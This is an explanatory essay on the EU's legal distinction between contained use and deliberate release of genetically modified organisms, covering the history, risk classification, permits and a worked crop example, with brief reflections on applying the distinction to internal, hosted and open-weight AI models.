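# Contained use and deliberate release in GMO law, and what the distinction offers AI regulation

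## Why does the law ask whether a modified organism is contained?

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genes people have altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. Crop plants, laboratory mice, bacteria and viruses can all be GMOs. The European Union, like several other jurisdictions, distinguishes two kinds of activity with them. Contained use is work behind barriers, for example in a laboratory or a fermentation plant. Deliberate release is the intentional introduction of the organism into the environment without such barriers, as when a seed company plants a trial field. Each has its own permits, risk assessments and later duties. The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model seems to face a similar choice between running the model only on its own computers and publishing it for anyone to copy, which raises the question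 of whether AI regulators could borrow the distinction.

### What reproduction changes

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which governs deliberate release, defines an organism as any "biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material". The way researchers make a modified bacterium shows why both capacities matter. The *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the steps. A researcher isolates DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts it with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that pieces from the two sources join when mixed, forming recombinant DNA. One of the pieces serves as a carrier, or vector. It is often a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself separately from the chromosome. The vector takes the foreign gene into a host cell, and when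 the host divides, each new cell contains the gene, so the researcher needs to make the alteration only once.

A car maker that discovers a faulty brake can stop production so that no more faulty cars are made, and each car that comes back for repair reduces the number on the road. A bacterium that can live in soil or water may go on dividing after the laboratory has closed, so the number at large depends on how well it grows and no longer on what the operator does. Recall can fail for the same reason. If a clean-up team destroys 99 per cent of a bacterial population and conditions still favour growth, the survivors need only seven rounds of division to restore it. The gene may also have moved into another species, in which case destroying the original host would not remove it. Bacteria of different species exchange DNA in nature, which is how antibiotic resistance spread so quickly among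 them.

The European Union's reasons, given in the preamble to its release directive, are that living organisms may reproduce, cross national frontiers and have irreversible effects. The legislators promised little about recall, writing only that means should be sought to make control or retrieval easier in the event of severe risk.

An escaped organism will not necessarily spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) expected most modified bacteria to die out, because a foreign gene is usually a burden on a cell that is already well adapted. In its worked example, a modified strain starts as 90 per cent of a population and grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural counterpart. After some 200 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour, the strain has fallen to one cell in a million. But a strain with a 10 per cent advantage would rise from one in a million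 to 90 per cent in a similar time. NIH acknowledged that a new gene might confer such an advantage in some cases, for example by making bacteria resistant to a drug or able to feed on a nutrient that competitors cannot use. The outcome depends on the difference in growth rate, and in 1976 there was hardly any data from which to estimate it.

### From the moratorium to the first rules

Molecular biologists themselves warned of the hazards of recombinant DNA. Participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study them, and the Academy formed a committee, which published an open letter in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: building plasmids that would carry antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacteria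 that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Much of the worry was about the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The eleven signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

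In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead behind barriers, and that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". It sets out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats, no eating at the bench and prompt disinfection. Low-risk work added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures likely to produce aerosols. Moderate-risk work required gloves and a room under negative pressure, so that air does not flow out. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving, and exhaust air that is burned or filtered.

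They emphasized biological barriers even more: host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and vectors that could grow only in specified hosts. Some experiments remained off limits, including cloning toxin genes and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might do harm.

Berg and colleagues admitted that the risk estimates behind this scale would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that little was known about how laboratory strains fare in the outside world. That ignorance goes a long way to explain why containment became the thing to settle first. No committee could measure the hazard of an organism that nobody had yet built, but it could find out whether a room had an air lock. Barriers also bought time, because an error of judgment about an organism in a sealed room is one that people can still correct. The organisers accordingly wanted protection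 to be heaviest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. (How the forecasts have held up since is a matter for the safety record.)

In June 1976, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, which replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter conditions. The Guidelines assigned each type of experiment specific levels of physical and biological containment (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). They were not law. At first they bound only research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies that paid for their own experiments did not have to comply.

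Deliberate release was one of five categories of experiment that NIH banned outright, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). In 1976 the director thought that release was not yet feasible and that he could reconsider the ban if it became so. A December 1978 revision of the Guidelines let the director grant exceptions. Field tests of maize and of tomato and tobacco plants won the director's approval in 1981 and 1983 respectively, but practical problems stopped both before planting.

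### The ice-minus case

The experiment that brought the matter to court concerned frost on crops. Certain bacteria on the leaves cause ice to form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, proposed to alter such bacteria so that they no longer triggered ice. They planned to apply the altered strain, which became known as "ice-minus", to potatoes, tomatoes and beans, and hoped it would displace the natural strain. The product was therefore supposed to work by spreading, at least on the treated plants.

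NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA first considered the plan in October 1982. Members asked about the number of sites, the limited information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted 7 to 5 in favour, with two abstentions. NIH's director withheld approval. After Lindow and Panopoulos cut the six proposed sites to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the test in June 1983. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued that September. On 18 May 1984, a week before the planned start, a district judge blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release.

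On appeal, the D.C. Circuit kept the order against the Berkeley test and lifted the wider one. The judges faulted NIH for not examining the environmental effects of the test, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires of federal agencies before they approve something; they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. The committee's minutes addressed dispersal in a single sentence, taken almost word for word from the applicants' proposal: insects or wind might carry some bacteria away, but the number of living cells would be very small and natural processes would limit their survival. That might have been a fair answer for a chemical, since a small leak stays small, but bacteria multiply, so a regulator can learn little from the starting number without an estimate of the growth rate. NIH had made the point itself in its environmental impact statement on the 1976 Guidelines, which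 the court quoted: "Subsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion of the hazardous agent."

The applicants' case had some merit, because bacteria that do not trigger frost already exist in nature through ordinary mutation, and nobody needed NIH's permission for those. A rule based on genetic modification and release will cover some organisms whose traits are familiar and whose risks may be slight. The argument for the rule is that the assessment comes before the field test, when underestimating the risk has not yet done any harm.

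### Two directives and a treaty

On 23 April 1990, the European Economic Community adopted separate directives on contained use and deliberate release. *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms (GMMs), a class that now includes microbes, viruses, and cultured animal and plant cells. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) covered the deliberate release of any GMO. In both preambles, legislators gave nearly the same reason for regulating, that organisms may reproduce and cross frontiers. But they based the contained-use directive on the treaty's environment article and the release directive on its internal market article, because released organisms become products and differing national rules could obstruct trade in them.

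Directive 2001/18/EC replaced the release directive, and the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) replaced the contained-use directive. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers the movement of "living modified organisms" between countries. The definitions are set side by side below.

| Text | Activity | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|
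| Council of the European Communities, 1990 release directive | Deliberate release: intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment | No "provisions for containment such as physical barriers", whether alone or together with chemical or biological ones |
| European Union, 2001 release directive | Deliberate release: intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment | "No specific containment measures" to limit contact with people and the environment and give them a high level of safety |
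| European Union, 2009 contained-use directive | Contained use: modifying, growing, storing, moving, destroying or otherwise using GMMs | "Specific containment measures" that limit contact and give a high level of safety |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, Cartagena Protocol | Contained use: an operation inside "a facility, installation or other physical structure" | Specific measures that "effectively limit" the organism's contact with, and impact on, the external environment |

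Both current EU definitions use the phrase "specific containment measures", and an activity is classed as contained use or deliberate release according to whether the operator uses such measures, regardless of how dangerous the organism is. The European Union sorts contained uses into four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4. A laboratory that keeps a modified, deadly virus behind air locks is therefore in the same legal category as one that grows a nearly harmless strain at an ordinary bench, while a farmer who plants a modified crop of no known hazard is carrying out a deliberate release. Once a use is classed as contained, the degree of danger determines how strong the barriers must be and whether the laboratory has to wait for consent. The one exception to the containment test is that the contained-use directive does not apply to types of GMM that meet set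 safety criteria and appear on an official list.

A change of wording between 1990 and 2009 fits this reading. In the 1990 preamble, the Council wanted micro-organisms classified by the risks they present, but in the 2009 preamble, legislators wanted the contained uses classified, which made the activity the object of regulation.

Deliberate release has to be intentional, so a leak from a laboratory does not count. The European Union treats a significant, unintended release that could present a hazard as an "accident", which the operator must report immediately to the competent authority, the national body in charge of these permits. Placing on the market is a separate legal trigger from deliberate release. In the European Union, it means making a GMO available to third parties "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so it includes giving seed away. It excludes supplying a modified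 organism to another laboratory that will use it only under suitable containment.

The Cartagena wording is more demanding because it requires a physical structure and measures that effectively limit contact with the outside environment. The definition matters because an organism destined for contained use can cross a border without the advance informed agreement procedure that the treaty otherwise requires. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Transit and Contained Use*, the parties have had to remind one another that even a "confined field trial" counts as introduction into the environment if it does not meet the definition of contained use. The treaty's rules also apply to sterile organisms.

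### The AI terms

For an AI developer, the thing to contain or release is mainly a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training that changes how the model behaves). Internal use means that only the developer uses the model. With hosted access, outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) while the developer keeps the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

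In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks might suit governance like that used for genetic engineering. He also warns that things without a physical form are far harder to govern than physical ones, and model weights, unlike bacteria, can travel over a network.

A regulator could try to apply GMO law's distinction between the laboratory and the field to the three ways of using a model. Internal use seems at first to resemble the laboratory, and open-weight release the field. Hosted access is harder to place because the weights stay on the developer's servers while people the developer doesn't know use the model in the outside world.

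## What must a laboratory do before it works with a modified organism?

A laboratory in the European Union that wants to work with a genetically modified micro-organism (GMM) must assess the risk, place the work in one of four classes and put up the barriers required for that class. It must also notify the competent authority and, for riskier work, wait for permission. Directive 2009/41/EC, the contained-use directive, sets these rules and places most of the duties on the "user", the person or organisation responsible for the work, such as a university, hospital or drug company.

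The user first has to check that the directive applies. It covers GMMs but not whole plants or animals, although a country may go further. Ireland's contained-use regulations also cover modified plants and animals, according to *Contained use of GMOs*, a guide from the Irish environmental regulator, the EPA. The directive excludes some techniques. One is mutagenesis, or causing mutations in an organism's own DNA, for instance with radiation. Another is "self-cloning", in which a researcher removes DNA from a cell and may put it back into the same species or a close relative, if the result is unlikely to cause disease.

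The directive's list of exempt GMMs is open only to strains proven, among other things, to be harmless to healthy people, animals and plants and to do no damage if they escape. The list was empty when the European Union adopted the directive in 2009, so a strain that met every criterion still needed an assessment.

### Assessing the risk

The user looks for hazards in each component of the modified organism: the recipient microbe, the inserted genetic material, the vector that carries it in, and the donor microbe if the work involves it directly. The user then considers the finished organism, since a harmless gene in a harmless host could still have unexpected effects. The European Union's list of harms to consider includes disease in people, animals and plants, and the possibility that no treatment would work. The user must also consider whether the organism could establish itself outdoors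 or pass its new gene to other organisms, even if nobody intends it to leave the building.

*Commission Decision 2000/608/EC* (2000), the European Commission's official guidance, splits the assessment into two procedures. In the first, the user judges how severe any harm would be, leaving aside how likely it is. For a microbe that causes disease, the user assumes that a susceptible person or animal has caught it and asks how ill they would become. This judgment, together with any built-in weakness of the organism, gives an initial class from 1 to 4.

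Existing lists of natural microbes help with this step. One is in the European Union's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (2000), which protects workers from biological agents and sorts the agents into four risk groups based on their effects on a healthy adult. The user can treat such a list only as a provisional guide, because a modification may make a microbe more dangerous, make it less dangerous or not change the danger at all. A list based on healthy adults is also little help in predicting what the microbe would do to a river or a field of wheat.

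As part of the first procedure, the user also estimates exposure, assuming the barriers for the initial class are in place. A large or concentrated culture could expose more people if a vessel failed, and some laboratory techniques release fine droplets into the air. The user also identifies how the organism could leave the building, such as through drains, waste, moving air or escaped insects, and considers whether it could survive where it ended up and whether anything there is vulnerable to it.

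In the second procedure, the user compares these findings with the initial class, which may be right, too low or too high. After choosing a final class, the user estimates exposure again to confirm that the barriers are good enough.

The classes have no numerical thresholds. The European Union, for example, calls the risk low in class 2 and moderate in class 3, and defines each class by the containment level that is "appropriate" for it, so class 2 work is work for which level 2 containment is appropriate. This definition is close to circular. A project's class therefore depends almost entirely on how well the user carries out the assessment, and two competent laboratories could put similar projects in different classes.

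The user classifies the work first because they know the strain and the planned procedures better than an official does. But the user also gains from choosing a lower class, which means cheaper barriers and less waiting. Legislators countered that incentive by requiring the user, in doubtful cases, to apply the stricter measures unless the competent authority agrees that there is enough evidence for lighter ones. The authority also checks the classification in the notifications it receives and may ask the user to amend it.

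These checks are weakest for class 1. The laboratory sends the authority a summary of the assessment when it first gives notice of its premises, but for later class 1 projects it only has to keep a record and produce it on request. If a laboratory wrongly puts a new project in class 1, the authority may not find out until an inspector asks for the record.

### Matching the barriers to the class

Each class has a containment level with the same number. The table lists some of the European Union's minimum measures for ordinary laboratories. "Optional" means that the user decides case by case, based on the risk assessment.

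| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gloves | No | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Control of airborne droplets | No | Minimise spread | Prevent spread | Prevent spread |
| Air pressure below that of surrounding rooms | No | No | Yes, unless the organism does not spread by air | Yes |
| Fine-particle filters on the air supply | No | No | Outgoing air, with the same exception | Incoming and outgoing air |
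| Entry through an airlock | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Autoclave (a steam steriliser) | On site | In the building | In the laboratory suite, or elsewhere under validated procedures | In the laboratory, with a door at each end |
| Killing GMMs in contaminated waste | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killing GMMs in water from sinks and showers | No | No | Optional | Yes |

Level 2 differs from level 1 mostly in working practices, including who may enter, how staff handle droplets and what happens to the waste. At level 3, the laboratory must also be separate from other areas, and staff must be able to seal it for fumigation. At level 4, staff also change all their clothing and footwear before they enter and leave. A laboratory can adopt most level 2 measures fairly quickly, but level 3 may require building work, so a project's class can determine whether it is affordable.

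At every level, users must train staff, maintain and test the equipment, keep disinfectant ready for spills and ban eating in the work area. They must also ban pipetting by mouth, which the scientists at Asilomar had forbidden only at the low-risk level and above.

Glasshouses, animal units and industrial production have separate tables. In a factory, the main barrier is usually a closed vessel. From level 2 upwards, the operator must keep live organisms inside a closed system and kill those in the bulk culture fluid before the fluid leaves it. From level 3 upwards, the surrounding area must be able to hold the vessel's entire contents if they spill.

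Barriers can be biological or chemical as well as physical. The European Commission gives the example of mutant microbes that cannot grow unless someone supplies a particular nutrient as biological containment, and disinfectant kept in the drains as chemical containment. Biological containment may still work after a physical barrier has failed, because the organism carries it wherever it goes. But a microbe may mutate again and recover the ability to grow without the nutrient, so the user has to consider how stable the disabling mutation is.

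A user may leave out a measure in the table, or combine measures from two levels, if the authority agrees. The exception for organisms that do not spread by air is useful for some group 3 agents, which the European Union marks with two asterisks in Directive 2000/54/EC because they do not normally infect people through the air.

### Getting permission

Before a laboratory first uses its premises for contained work, it must notify the authority. It must describe the building and the work, state the class of the work, and name the people in charge of safety and give their training. Further requirements depend on the class and on which kinds of work the authority already knows about at that address. The steps below come from the directive's articles on notification and consent, as the European Union adopted them.

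| Planned work | What the user must do | When work may begin |
|---|---|---|
| First class 1 project in new premises | Notify the premises, with a summary of the assessment and details of waste management | After notification |
| Later class 1 projects | Keep a record of each assessment | At once |
| Class 2, in premises already notified for class 2 or higher | Notify the project | At once, if the user has met any earlier consent requirements |
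| Class 2, in other premises | Notify the project | After 45 days if the authority does not object, or sooner if it agrees |
| Class 3 or 4, in premises already notified for class 3 or higher, with any required consent for the same or a higher class | Notify the project and send the full assessment | Only with written consent; the authority must decide within 45 days |
| Class 3 or 4, in all other cases | Notify the project and send the full assessment | Only with written consent; the authority must decide within 90 days |

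The largest step in the table is between class 2 and class 3. If the authority does not reply to a notification, a laboratory may start class 2 work in new premises after 45 days, but it may not start class 3 work without the authority's approval, however late the decision is. The European Commission's *Report on the experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) describes the first class 2 use as needing "prior consent", but under the directive the absence of an objection is enough. When an authority is short of staff, the backlog delays class 3 work, while class 2 work may go ahead without anyone having examined it properly.

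The deadlines also exclude any time the authority spends waiting for further information or consulting the public. The authority may set conditions, limit how long the work can last, or order the user to suspend it until the authority has approved a change. Even so, the current rules have simpler procedures and shorter notification periods than the 1990 directive, according to *EU Regulatory Framework*, a summary by the Belgian biosafety service (biosafety.be).

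The user must provide more information for higher classes. For class 2, the user sends a summary of the assessment, the identity of the organism, the purpose of the work, the approximate culture volumes and the treatment of waste. For classes 3 and 4, the user must also describe the parts of the installation and explain how staff will check that the barriers still work.

Some of this becomes public. A user can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details confidential, but not the organism's general characteristics, the location, the class, the containment measures or the foreseeable effects. Each country decides whether to consult the public on a project.

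The user thus has separate duties for the premises and for the work done there. The European Union explains in the preamble that the authority needs to be satisfied that an installation is suitable, and also needs to be told about specific operations according to their risk. Both checks are needed because a well-built laboratory might take on a project too dangerous for it, and a low-risk project might still be unsafe in a room with a faulty steriliser. Regulating the premises also saves time later, since a laboratory the authority already knows can start new class 2 work on the day it sends the notification.

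### A glowing bacterium, twice

Suppose a university group wants to make bacteria glow green so that students can count them under a microscope. The recipient is a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* that does not cause disease and cannot make a nutrient it needs to grow. The inserted gene, originally from a jellyfish, codes for a fluorescent protein and is used only as a marker, to make the cells easy to see. The vector is a plasmid that cannot transfer itself to other bacteria.

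The group finds nothing in the recipient, the gene or the plasmid that is likely to cause disease or damage the environment, and no reason to think the combination would, so the work's initial class is 1. The group then considers exposure. The students will use small flasks and ordinary procedures, and any cells that reach a drain would probably die for lack of the nutrient, so the final class is also 1. The group notifies the regulator of its premises, includes a summary of the assessment and its plans for waste, and can then begin at an ordinary bench. If it later wants the bacteria to glow red, it writes a new assessment and keeps it on file.

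The following year, the group wants to test whether a kitchen disinfectant removes bacteria from worktops. It plans to put the same green gene into a natural strain that causes mild, treatable stomach upsets. The gene is still harmless, but the recipient strain can make people ill, so it no longer meets the conditions for class 1. The group would probably put the work in class 2.

The group must now restrict access, put a biohazard sign on the door, limit the spread of droplets and kill the bacteria in all contaminated waste, with an autoclave in the same building. Whether staff need gloves or a safety cabinet depends on the assessment. Since the group has notified the authority only of class 1 work at these premises, it must send a new notification and wait up to 45 days.

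A change of scale might have had less effect. If the group grew the original, disabled strain in a large tank, it would have to reconsider exposure and use the table for industrial work. But the European Commission notes that large scale "does not necessarily mean high risk", and the project might well stay in class 1. The group could try to lower the second project's class by using a weakened version of the stomach bug, but it would need evidence that the strain would stay weak.

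### Accidents, inspections and changes of plan

Under EU rules, an emergency plan must exist before work begins if a failure of containment could lead to serious danger, immediate or delayed, for people outside the premises or for the environment. The authority must make sure that someone has drawn up the plan, unless one already exists under other EU legislation. Bodies that an accident could affect must receive information about the plan without having to ask for it. Neighbouring countries that might be affected also receive this information.

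A significant, unintended release counts as an accident if it could present an immediate or delayed hazard, even if nobody has fallen ill. The user must immediately tell the authority what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantities, what the user has done about it, and whatever the authority needs to assess the effects. National governments then alert any other country at risk and report to the Commission, which keeps a register of accidents and their causes so that other laboratories can avoid repeating them.

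The directive does not define "significant". Some national authorities have issued criteria, such as the amount released, the possible hazard and the containment level. The European Commission found that in most cases authorities rely on biosafety officers to judge each release individually. Countries reported no accidents for 2022 to 2024, but several described minor leaks, power cuts and equipment failures that they did not consider significant. This flexibility means that laboratories need not report every spill of harmless bacteria, but also that the register will omit many near misses from which other laboratories might have learned.

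National authorities must organise inspections, but the directive sets no minimum number. Inspections matter a good deal because the system begins with the user's own assessment, and an authority cannot learn from notifications about a laboratory that never sends one. In some countries, inspectors have found laboratories that had started work without notifying anyone.

The user must review a completed assessment periodically, and immediately if the barriers are no longer adequate, the class is no longer correct or new scientific knowledge casts doubt on the assessment. If the user changes the work in a way that could significantly affect the risk, or learns something relevant, it must inform the authority as soon as possible and amend the notification. If the authority obtains new information from another source, it may order the user to modify, suspend or end the project. The power to suspend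 is more useful here than after a release, because the organisms are still contained.

### Duties before there is a product

These duties apply before anyone has a product to sell, because the European Union counts modifying a micro-organism as contained use. A university that never intends to market anything has the same duties as a drug company, and keeping a modified strain in a freezer still counts as contained use. A similar AI rule would cover a model that its developer trains and runs but never offers to anyone else.

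A user who sends a GMM by road, rail, water or air does not have to classify the journey or notify the authorities of it, but must still assess its risks. If someone discards live GMMs without specific containment measures, the European Union treats the disposal as outside the contained-use directive, and the release rules may apply.

A laboratory that buys a GMM marketed with consent under the release directive may store, grow and use it without following the contained-use directive, if it meets any conditions of that consent. The exemption also covers products approved under other EU laws that require a similar environmental risk assessment.

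## What must be shown before a modified organism is released?

Anyone who wants to plant or sell a modified organism in the European Union must first assess its effects on health and the environment, then wait for written consent. A lack of reply from the authority, which can be enough for class 2 laboratory work, does not count as consent. Part C of Directive 2001/18/EC, the release directive, covers placing organisms on the market, and Part B covers releases for any other purpose, such as field trials. Under the preamble, authorities should consent only when "satisfied that the release will be safe". The articles do not define how small a risk must be to count as safe, so the authority has to judge each case on the applicant's evidence.

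Suppose a seed company inserts a bacterial gene into oilseed rape so that the plants survive a herbicide that kills ordinary rape and most weeds. Farmers could then spray their fields after the crop has come up. Oilseed rape is a hard case because it sheds seed at harvest that can sprout years later, and its pollen can fertilise some wild relatives.

### From the greenhouse to the field

The company grows its first plants in a greenhouse, where national law sets the required barriers. Planting the oilseed rape in an open field is a deliberate release, however small the plot.

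Under the European Union's step-by-step principle, set out in recital 24 of the preamble, "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually", but "only if" an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one can be taken. Even after five years without incident in a greenhouse, the company is not entitled to a field trial if nobody has evaluated what happened there. If a first trial shows that the oilseed rape crosses with wild plants more often than expected, the company may have to stay at that scale or go back indoors.

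The principle does not specify how many steps there should be or how large each can be. It is also only a recital, which explains the law but does not itself impose a duty. The articles give it some force by requiring an application to sell a GMO to include results from research releases. Another recital rules out marketing a GMO unless it has performed satisfactorily in field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

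### Comparing the crop with its parent

The company carries out the environmental risk assessment, and the authority checks whether it is adequate. The European Union's *Principles for the Environmental Risk Assessment* (2001), an annex to the directive, sets out the method. The European Commission rewrote much of the annex in 2018.

The assessment is based on comparing the modified plant with a similar unmodified one, usually the parent variety. All oilseed rape sheds seed, so the company has to find out whether the modified rape sheds more, or whether its seed survives longer. The comparison also covers how people use the plant, so the company would compare ordinary rape, sprayed as farmers usually spray it, with modified rape sprayed with the herbicide it tolerates.

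The comparison makes the task manageable because the company does not have to account for every property of oilseed rape. But a crop can compare well simply because the farming it replaces is already harmful. The method also needs a suitable parent for comparison, which may be hard to find for an AI model.

For plants, the European Union lists seven areas of risk:

1. persistence and invasiveness, including the spread of genes to other plants
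2. the spread of genes to micro-organisms
3. effects on target organisms, such as the pests that an insect-killing plant is meant to control
4. effects on other organisms
5. effects of the way farmers grow, manage and harvest the crop
6. effects on natural cycles, such as the movement of nitrogen through soil
7. effects on human and animal health.

The company must go through the same six steps for each relevant area. The third area would probably matter little for the oilseed rape, which is not designed to act on a pest.

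### The six steps

**Hazard identification.** The company first lists what the modification has changed. The crop is meant to survive the herbicide, but there may also be unintended changes, such as seed that stays dormant for longer. The company then identifies the harm each change could do, and it must include even unlikely harms. For example, pollen could carry the tolerance gene to a wild relative beside the field, producing weeds that the herbicide no longer kills.

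The company must describe how the harm would occur, decide what to measure and, where possible, form a testable hypothesis. The hypothesis might be that crosses between the crop and the wild plant produce no more seed than the wild plant does. The company must also record gaps in its knowledge and weaknesses in its methods.

**Hazard characterisation.** The company now assumes the harm has happened and estimates how serious it would be. Tolerant weeds might be a minor nuisance where farmers have other ways to kill them, but a bigger problem where farmers depend on this herbicide. The company gives a figure if it can. Otherwise it grades the harm as high, moderate, low or negligible and explains what the grade means.

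**Exposure characterisation** estimates how likely the harm is. For the weeds, that depends on how far the pollen travels, whether the wild relative grows nearby and whether the two flower at the same time. The likelihood might be rated negligible for a single plot in a district without the wild relative, but the company could hardly claim the same for fields all over Europe.

In the **risk characterisation**, the company combines the seriousness of each harm with its likelihood and describes the uncertainty. The annex contains no formula for combining grades, so two assessors could agree that a harm is moderate and its likelihood low but still disagree about the resulting risk.

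If a risk needs managing, the company proposes proportionate measures. In a trial, staff could keep the oilseed rape well away from related plants, clean the machinery and pull up seedlings in later years. Once the crop is on sale, the company has to rely on thousands of farmers to carry out the measures, which might include alternating herbicides.

In the **overall conclusion**, the company evaluates the risk that remains with those measures in place and says what the monitoring plan should look for. In an application to sell the crop, it must also explain its assumptions. An assessor would want to know, for instance, whether the conclusion still holds if many farmers use the same herbicide every year.

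### Effects that a trial may miss

The European Union requires the assessment to cover indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones. If the new protein in the oilseed rape poisoned an animal that ate it, the effect would be direct. If farmers killed more weeds, and birds then had fewer weed seeds to eat, the effect on the birds would be indirect, because it resulted from a change in farming. Delayed effects may appear only after the release has ended, for example when buried seed sprouts in a later crop.

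The company must also consider the accumulated effects of many consents. One herbicide-tolerant crop may change little. But if a farmer grows oilseed rape, maize and beet that all tolerate the same herbicide, the same land may be sprayed with it every year, which favours any weed that survives. An assessment of the rape alone would miss this, so the company must take account of GMOs already in use.

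A trial lasting a few seasons on a few hectares cannot reproduce ten years of spraying across a region. For long-term harms, the European Union therefore relies on desk studies, which draw on past experience, existing data or mathematical models. The step-by-step principle has the same weakness, since a small release reveals only effects that occur at a small scale.

A company needs more evidence to sell a modified crop than to run a trial. For a trial, it can base its assessment on existing data. To sell the crop, it must generate missing data where possible and justify any gap it cannot fill. It must also supply the raw data from its studies and, where possible, state how large an effect each study was meant to detect. This matters because a study that is too small may miss a real difference between the crop and its parent.

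The company must also choose field sites that represent the places where farmers might grow the crop, and show that any data from outside Europe is relevant to conditions in the EU. If the company later crosses the oilseed rape with another modified variety, it must assess the combination too, because the traits may interact.

### Permission for a trial

The company applies to the competent authority of the country where the trial will take place. It sends the risk assessment with a technical dossier that describes the plant, the site, the staff and their training, and the plans for monitoring, waste and emergencies. One application can cover several sites in that country if the plant and the purpose are the same. A trial in a second country needs separate consent.

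The authority has 90 days to approve or reject the trial, not counting time spent waiting for further information. In the meantime, it sends a summary to the Commission, which passes it on to the other member states. They have 30 days to comment but cannot veto the trial.

The European Union requires every member state to consult the public about a proposed trial, but consultation on contained use is optional. The consultation period must be "reasonable", with no fixed length, and can add no more than 30 days to the authority's deadline. The company can ask to keep some information confidential, but not the location, the purpose of the release, the risk assessment or the emergency plans. Neighbours can therefore read the company's reasoning as well as learn about the trial.

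If the authority consents, the company must keep to any conditions of the consent. If it then discovers that the pollen travels further than it assumed, it must act immediately to protect health and the environment, and it must tell the authority and revise its safety measures. The authority can order it to change, suspend or end the trial. After the trial, the company reports what it has learned about risk, and it cannot sell the harvest without separate consent to market it.

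If authorities have enough experience of a type of GMO in a particular ecosystem, the Commission can reduce the information a company must provide. The company must still wait for written consent before releasing the organism.

### Permission to sell

The main differences between the two procedures in the directive are as follows.

| | Field trial (Part B) | Placing on the market (Part C) |
|---|---|---|
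| Where the company applies | The country where the trial will take place | The country where the product will first go on sale |
| What the authority does within 90 days | Approves or rejects the trial | Writes an assessment report |
| Role of other countries | They can comment within 30 days | They can object within 60 days of receiving the report |
| Role of the public | National consultation | 30 days to send comments to the Commission |
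| Where the consent applies | The approved trial | The whole EU, subject to its conditions |
| How long it lasts | As the consent provides | Up to ten years, renewable |

Consent to sell a GMO affects every member state, so the other states can object as well as comment. Under Part C, the national authority that wrote the report grants the consent if nobody objects or if the countries settle their differences within 105 days. The decision moves to EU level only if an objection remains. The EU then has 120 days to decide, and if the decision is favourable, the national authority issues the consent.

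The time limits add up to about seven months if no one objects and a little over a year if an objection has to be decided at EU level. These totals exclude the time spent waiting for further information or scientific advice, and the time the Council takes to act, so a real application may take much longer.

An authority that considers the product unsafe rejects the application, but the company can apply again in another country. The authority must wait 15 days after sending the company a negative report before forwarding the report to the Commission, which gives the company time to withdraw the application first. A second opinion may correct an overcautious authority, but the option to reapply also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient one. The other countries could still object.

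Part C does not apply to products authorised under another EU law that has an equivalent environmental risk assessment and similar safeguards. Oil from the oilseed rape would go into food and the crushed seed into animal feed, so the company would probably apply under Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003, which covers genetically modified food and feed. Part C would be the usual route for a product not used as food or feed, such as a cut flower.

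Under the food and feed regulation, an application for a living crop must still include an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, gives an opinion on both food safety and environmental risks, though a national authority may carry out part of the assessment. The Commission and the member states then decide at EU level whether to accept the risk and grant authorisation.

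### Watching the crop after approval

Commercial planting is the first full-scale test of the oilseed rape, so the company's duties continue after approval. It must monitor the crop as the consent requires and report to the Commission and the national authorities, and the results become public. The European Union intends monitoring to detect unforeseen effects as well as those predicted in the risk assessment. Unforeseen effects are difficult to plan for, and a farmer's report may be more useful than a scheduled survey.

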